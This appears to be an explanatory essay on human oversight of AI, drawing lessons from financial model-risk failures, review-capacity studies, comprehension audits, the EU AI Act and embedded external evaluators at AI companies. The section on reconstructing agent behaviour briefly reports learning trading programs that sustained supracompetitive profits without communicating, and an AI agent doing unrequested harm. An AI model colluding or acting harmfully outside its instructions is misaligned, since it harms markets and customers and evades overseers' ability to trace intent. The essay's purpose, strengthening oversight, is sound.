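In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

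The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
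| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how well anyone understood the code.

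The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch. For a risk manager, this is like a good back-test from a calm period, which is reassuring about ordinary errors but much less so about rare ones.

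Asking people to check everything is not a good solution. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline cases and the kinds of answer the system marked badly. The workshops were small and explored what reviewers need, so they don't show which approach catches more errors. Checking selectively also requires knowing where the system is weak, just as a bank that concentrates on its riskiest models has to know which ones they are.

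Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose checking a sample of AI research in depth. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. JPMorgan's validators had no comparable power when the bank used models they had rejected.

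Suppose nobody understands 20 percent of a company's projects, and an auditor examines ten projects at random. The chance of finding at least one that nobody understands is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the share is 5 percent, the chance falls to 40 percent. A small sample can therefore expose a widespread problem but will often miss a rare one. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that makes staff's understanding a condition for continuing AI development, so nobody knows how well such audits would work.

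### Understanding work that people could read

AI-written code is in one way easier to oversee than a machine-learned trading model, because an expert can read it. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI could produce more work than humans can oversee long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. That person could approve work without being able to explain it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and on how often staff intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues found none that measured what staff understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI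 researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The proposed audits define understanding more precisely than RTS 6, whose standard is a "general understanding". Staff would need thorough knowledge of a project's design and how its code behaves, and good familiarity with its main findings. They would not have to explain an AI model's inner workings beyond what experts in the field generally can. This limit is sensible because a test that nobody can pass would soon become a formality.

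An overseer's knowledge can also go out of date without anyone at the firm changing anything. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that financial firms' controls are mostly designed for models that behave the same way between reviews, but some AI systems retrain regularly or depend on a model that a vendor can update. Comparing live settings with approved ones could have exposed the changes at Two Sigma, but it would miss a vendor's update that left the firm's own settings unchanged. A firm could instead run the same test cases every week and investigate when the answers change.

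In a LinkedIn poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88 percent of the finance professionals who responded reported having no working governance framework for agentic AI. Because respondents chose whether to take part, the poll is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Regulatory filings are better evidence. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal governance policy, though others may have had one without mentioning it.

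### Stopping an agent without a loss figure

The best example from finance for AI companies is Tyler Capital's decision to stop an algorithm because staff could no longer monitor it properly. A company can stop an AI agent for the same reason, without putting a number on the possible harm. It can also decide in advance who may stop the agent, and let that person act before anyone has found the cause of the problem.

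Even when monitoring works, it is harder to know when to intervene with an AI agent than with a trading system. Knight's staff could see a large unexplained position within minutes, whereas someone watching an agent may see only a long series of reasonable-looking steps. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. If it has moved half of a customer database to a new system, the company may be left with two incomplete copies, much as a trading firm can be left with one half of a paired trade.

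The person with the stop button also needs a real choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. These findings describe how participants felt, not how well they performed, but they suggest that a nominal role may weaken the sense of responsibility it is meant to create.

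### Reconstructing what an agent did

Reconstructing what AI agents did may be easier than reconstructing the Flash Crash. A company that runs its own agent can record every command and changed file on one system, so it doesn't have to match clocks and customer codes across many exchanges. Similar matching would be needed if agents from several companies interacted.

Investigators had Navinder Sarao's emails to programmers as evidence of his intent. Intent would be harder to establish with an AI agent, which might do something harmful that nobody requested. In research by Dou and colleagues, described by Aldridge and Krawciw, simulated trading programs that learned by trial and error kept their profits above competitive levels without any agreement or communication. A regulator who searched for an instruction to collude would find none, and would have to rerun the programs under different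 conditions to learn what produced the behaviour.

The law can avoid part of this difficulty by making the company responsible whatever the program "intended". RTS 6 already does this for trading algorithms that firms buy from vendors, and the Air Canada ruling had a similar effect for a chatbot. But assigning responsibility only determines who pays, so engineers still have to find the cause of a failure to prevent a repeat.

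### Keeping reviewers in practice

The findings about skills that people lost or never learned apply most directly to AI oversight, because they concern how people learn and forget. An engineer who stops reading code could lose the ability to judge it, as the accountants lost their grasp of the tax rules, and a new engineer might never acquire it. Gan and Gan's model also implies that a company with an excellent automated reviewer has little financial reason to keep its people in practice.

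At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Nobody knows whether three detailed reviews a month are enough to maintain a reviewer's skill. The company could find out by planting errors and checking whether reviewers who comment often catch more of them than similarly experienced reviewers who seldom comment.

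### What the law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to enable overseers to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely

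Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles therefore cover overseers' knowledge and authority fairly well, but they do not set a minimum time for each review or require recent practice at working without the system.

Trading algorithms are not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. According to the National Law Review, the list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A European bank might therefore have to meet Article 14 for the model that scores its loan applicants, while RTS 6 governs its share-trading algorithm.

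Most of these high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI and now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

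SR 26-2, the US bank guidance on model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learned models. For whatever falls outside it, the agencies tell banks to choose controls using their existing risk management and governance. Waiting to write rules for these systems has some merit, since rules written for this year's agents may fit next year's badly, but it leaves each bank to decide what effective challenge means for the systems its validators probably understand least.

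According to the accounting firm KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies' planned request for information covers AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Such a request collects comments and creates no duties, so banks would not learn what examiners expect until a further step. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, also covered generative and agentic AI in a 2025 report. Aldridge and Krawciw write that the report identified governance gaps but did not set out controls that firms could implement.

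### Examiners inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to copy bank supervisors' use of resident examiners. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

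| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for access | Law | The company's consent | Agreements with the company |
| Extent of access | The bank's books and records | Close to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
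| Power to force changes | Formal orders and penalties | No legal power | No legal power |

METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it has the right to publish what it finds and need not wait for a scandal. The public learned what the OCC had missed at JPMorgan largely because a Senate committee investigated. In November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic, saying that a risk report the company had issued in August understated how much its AI progress had accelerated.

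METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

The banking comparison also shows why access alone is not enough. The OCC had about 65 people at JPMorgan and the legal power to demand answers, yet its examiners dropped a question when the bank did not reply. METR has six people at Anthropic and depends on the company's cooperation. Evaluators could help by publishing a list of the requests a company refused or left unanswered. They could also conduct the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, since they would already know the staff and projects.

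### When a human check makes a bad system look safe

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, and often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. A policy that relies on them therefore gives the public a false sense of security, lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm, and shifts the blame to a junior employee when something goes wrong.

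In one of Green's examples, London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In the studies he cites, explanations of a system's recommendations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. He also cites contrary evidence that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

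JPMorgan's new VaR model is an example of oversight lending credibility to a bad system. Executives might have been more suspicious of a risk estimate that halved overnight if validators had not approved the model.

But Green's criticism applies to people who judge an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them. Many of finance's better controls, such as capping positions or refusing to approve a model, don't involve judging each decision as it is made. Green's own remedy is closer to these controls. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval.

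Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a partial reply by setting out what an effective overseer needs:

- **Causal power:** the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which JPMorgan's validators often lacked.
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy, which Knight's staff lacked.
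- **Self-control:** the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away.
- **Fitting intentions:** a genuine wish to reduce the risk.

On this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so a company couldn't fairly blame a reviewer who had 15 seconds to read each case and no power to reject it. This answers Green's concern about blame, but not his claim that people can't do the job. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is enough in a given setting, and listing what overseers need doesn't prove that they can have it. An organisation could find out whether people can do the job on its own system by planting errors for reviewers to catch. If capable reviewers miss most of the errors even with enough time, information and authority, Green is right about that system, and the organisation should not rely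 on their review.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can easily see whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer could catch an error. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This shows that having a qualified person in the role is not enough, though it doesn't mean the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

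### Whether finance's failures were only about incentives

One could argue that bankers ignored warnings because they were making money, so we can learn little about AI from their failures. The strongest example is JPMorgan, where the people who wanted the new VaR model were over their risk limit. At UBS, the super-senior slices earned the desk a steady profit as long as nobody questioned them.

Incentives explain other cases poorly. Everyone at Knight had a strong reason to stop the losses, and it still took them 45 minutes. The accountants gained nothing from forgetting what their software did. Some compliance staff who did not understand their firms' order limits worked at firms risking their own money. Better incentives would probably have prevented part of the London Whale losses, but they would not have helped Knight's engineers identify the faulty server.

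The failures that did come from incentives are relevant to AI too. The software company in the study by He and colleagues measured success by merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held one up worked against the target. AI developers also compete to release models quickly. Their incentives could be worse than a trading firm's, because a trading firm usually pays for its own mistakes within days, while an AI developer may never pay in full for the harm it causes other people.

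Sterz and colleagues found little in the AI Act about whether overseers want to do the job well, although its penalties give companies a reason to comply. They also warn that making overseers accountable can backfire. If overseers must write a report after every override but not after an approval, approving becomes easier. A company could remove that bias by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of approvals.

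An organisation can test whether its reviewers lack motivation or skill by paying them for accuracy. Suppose they normally find 12 of 40 planted errors. The organisation then gives them a new set of similar difficulty, with a bonus for each error found and a deduction for each false alarm. If they find 30, they already had most of the skill but lacked motivation. If they still find about 12, they need more time, better information or more training.
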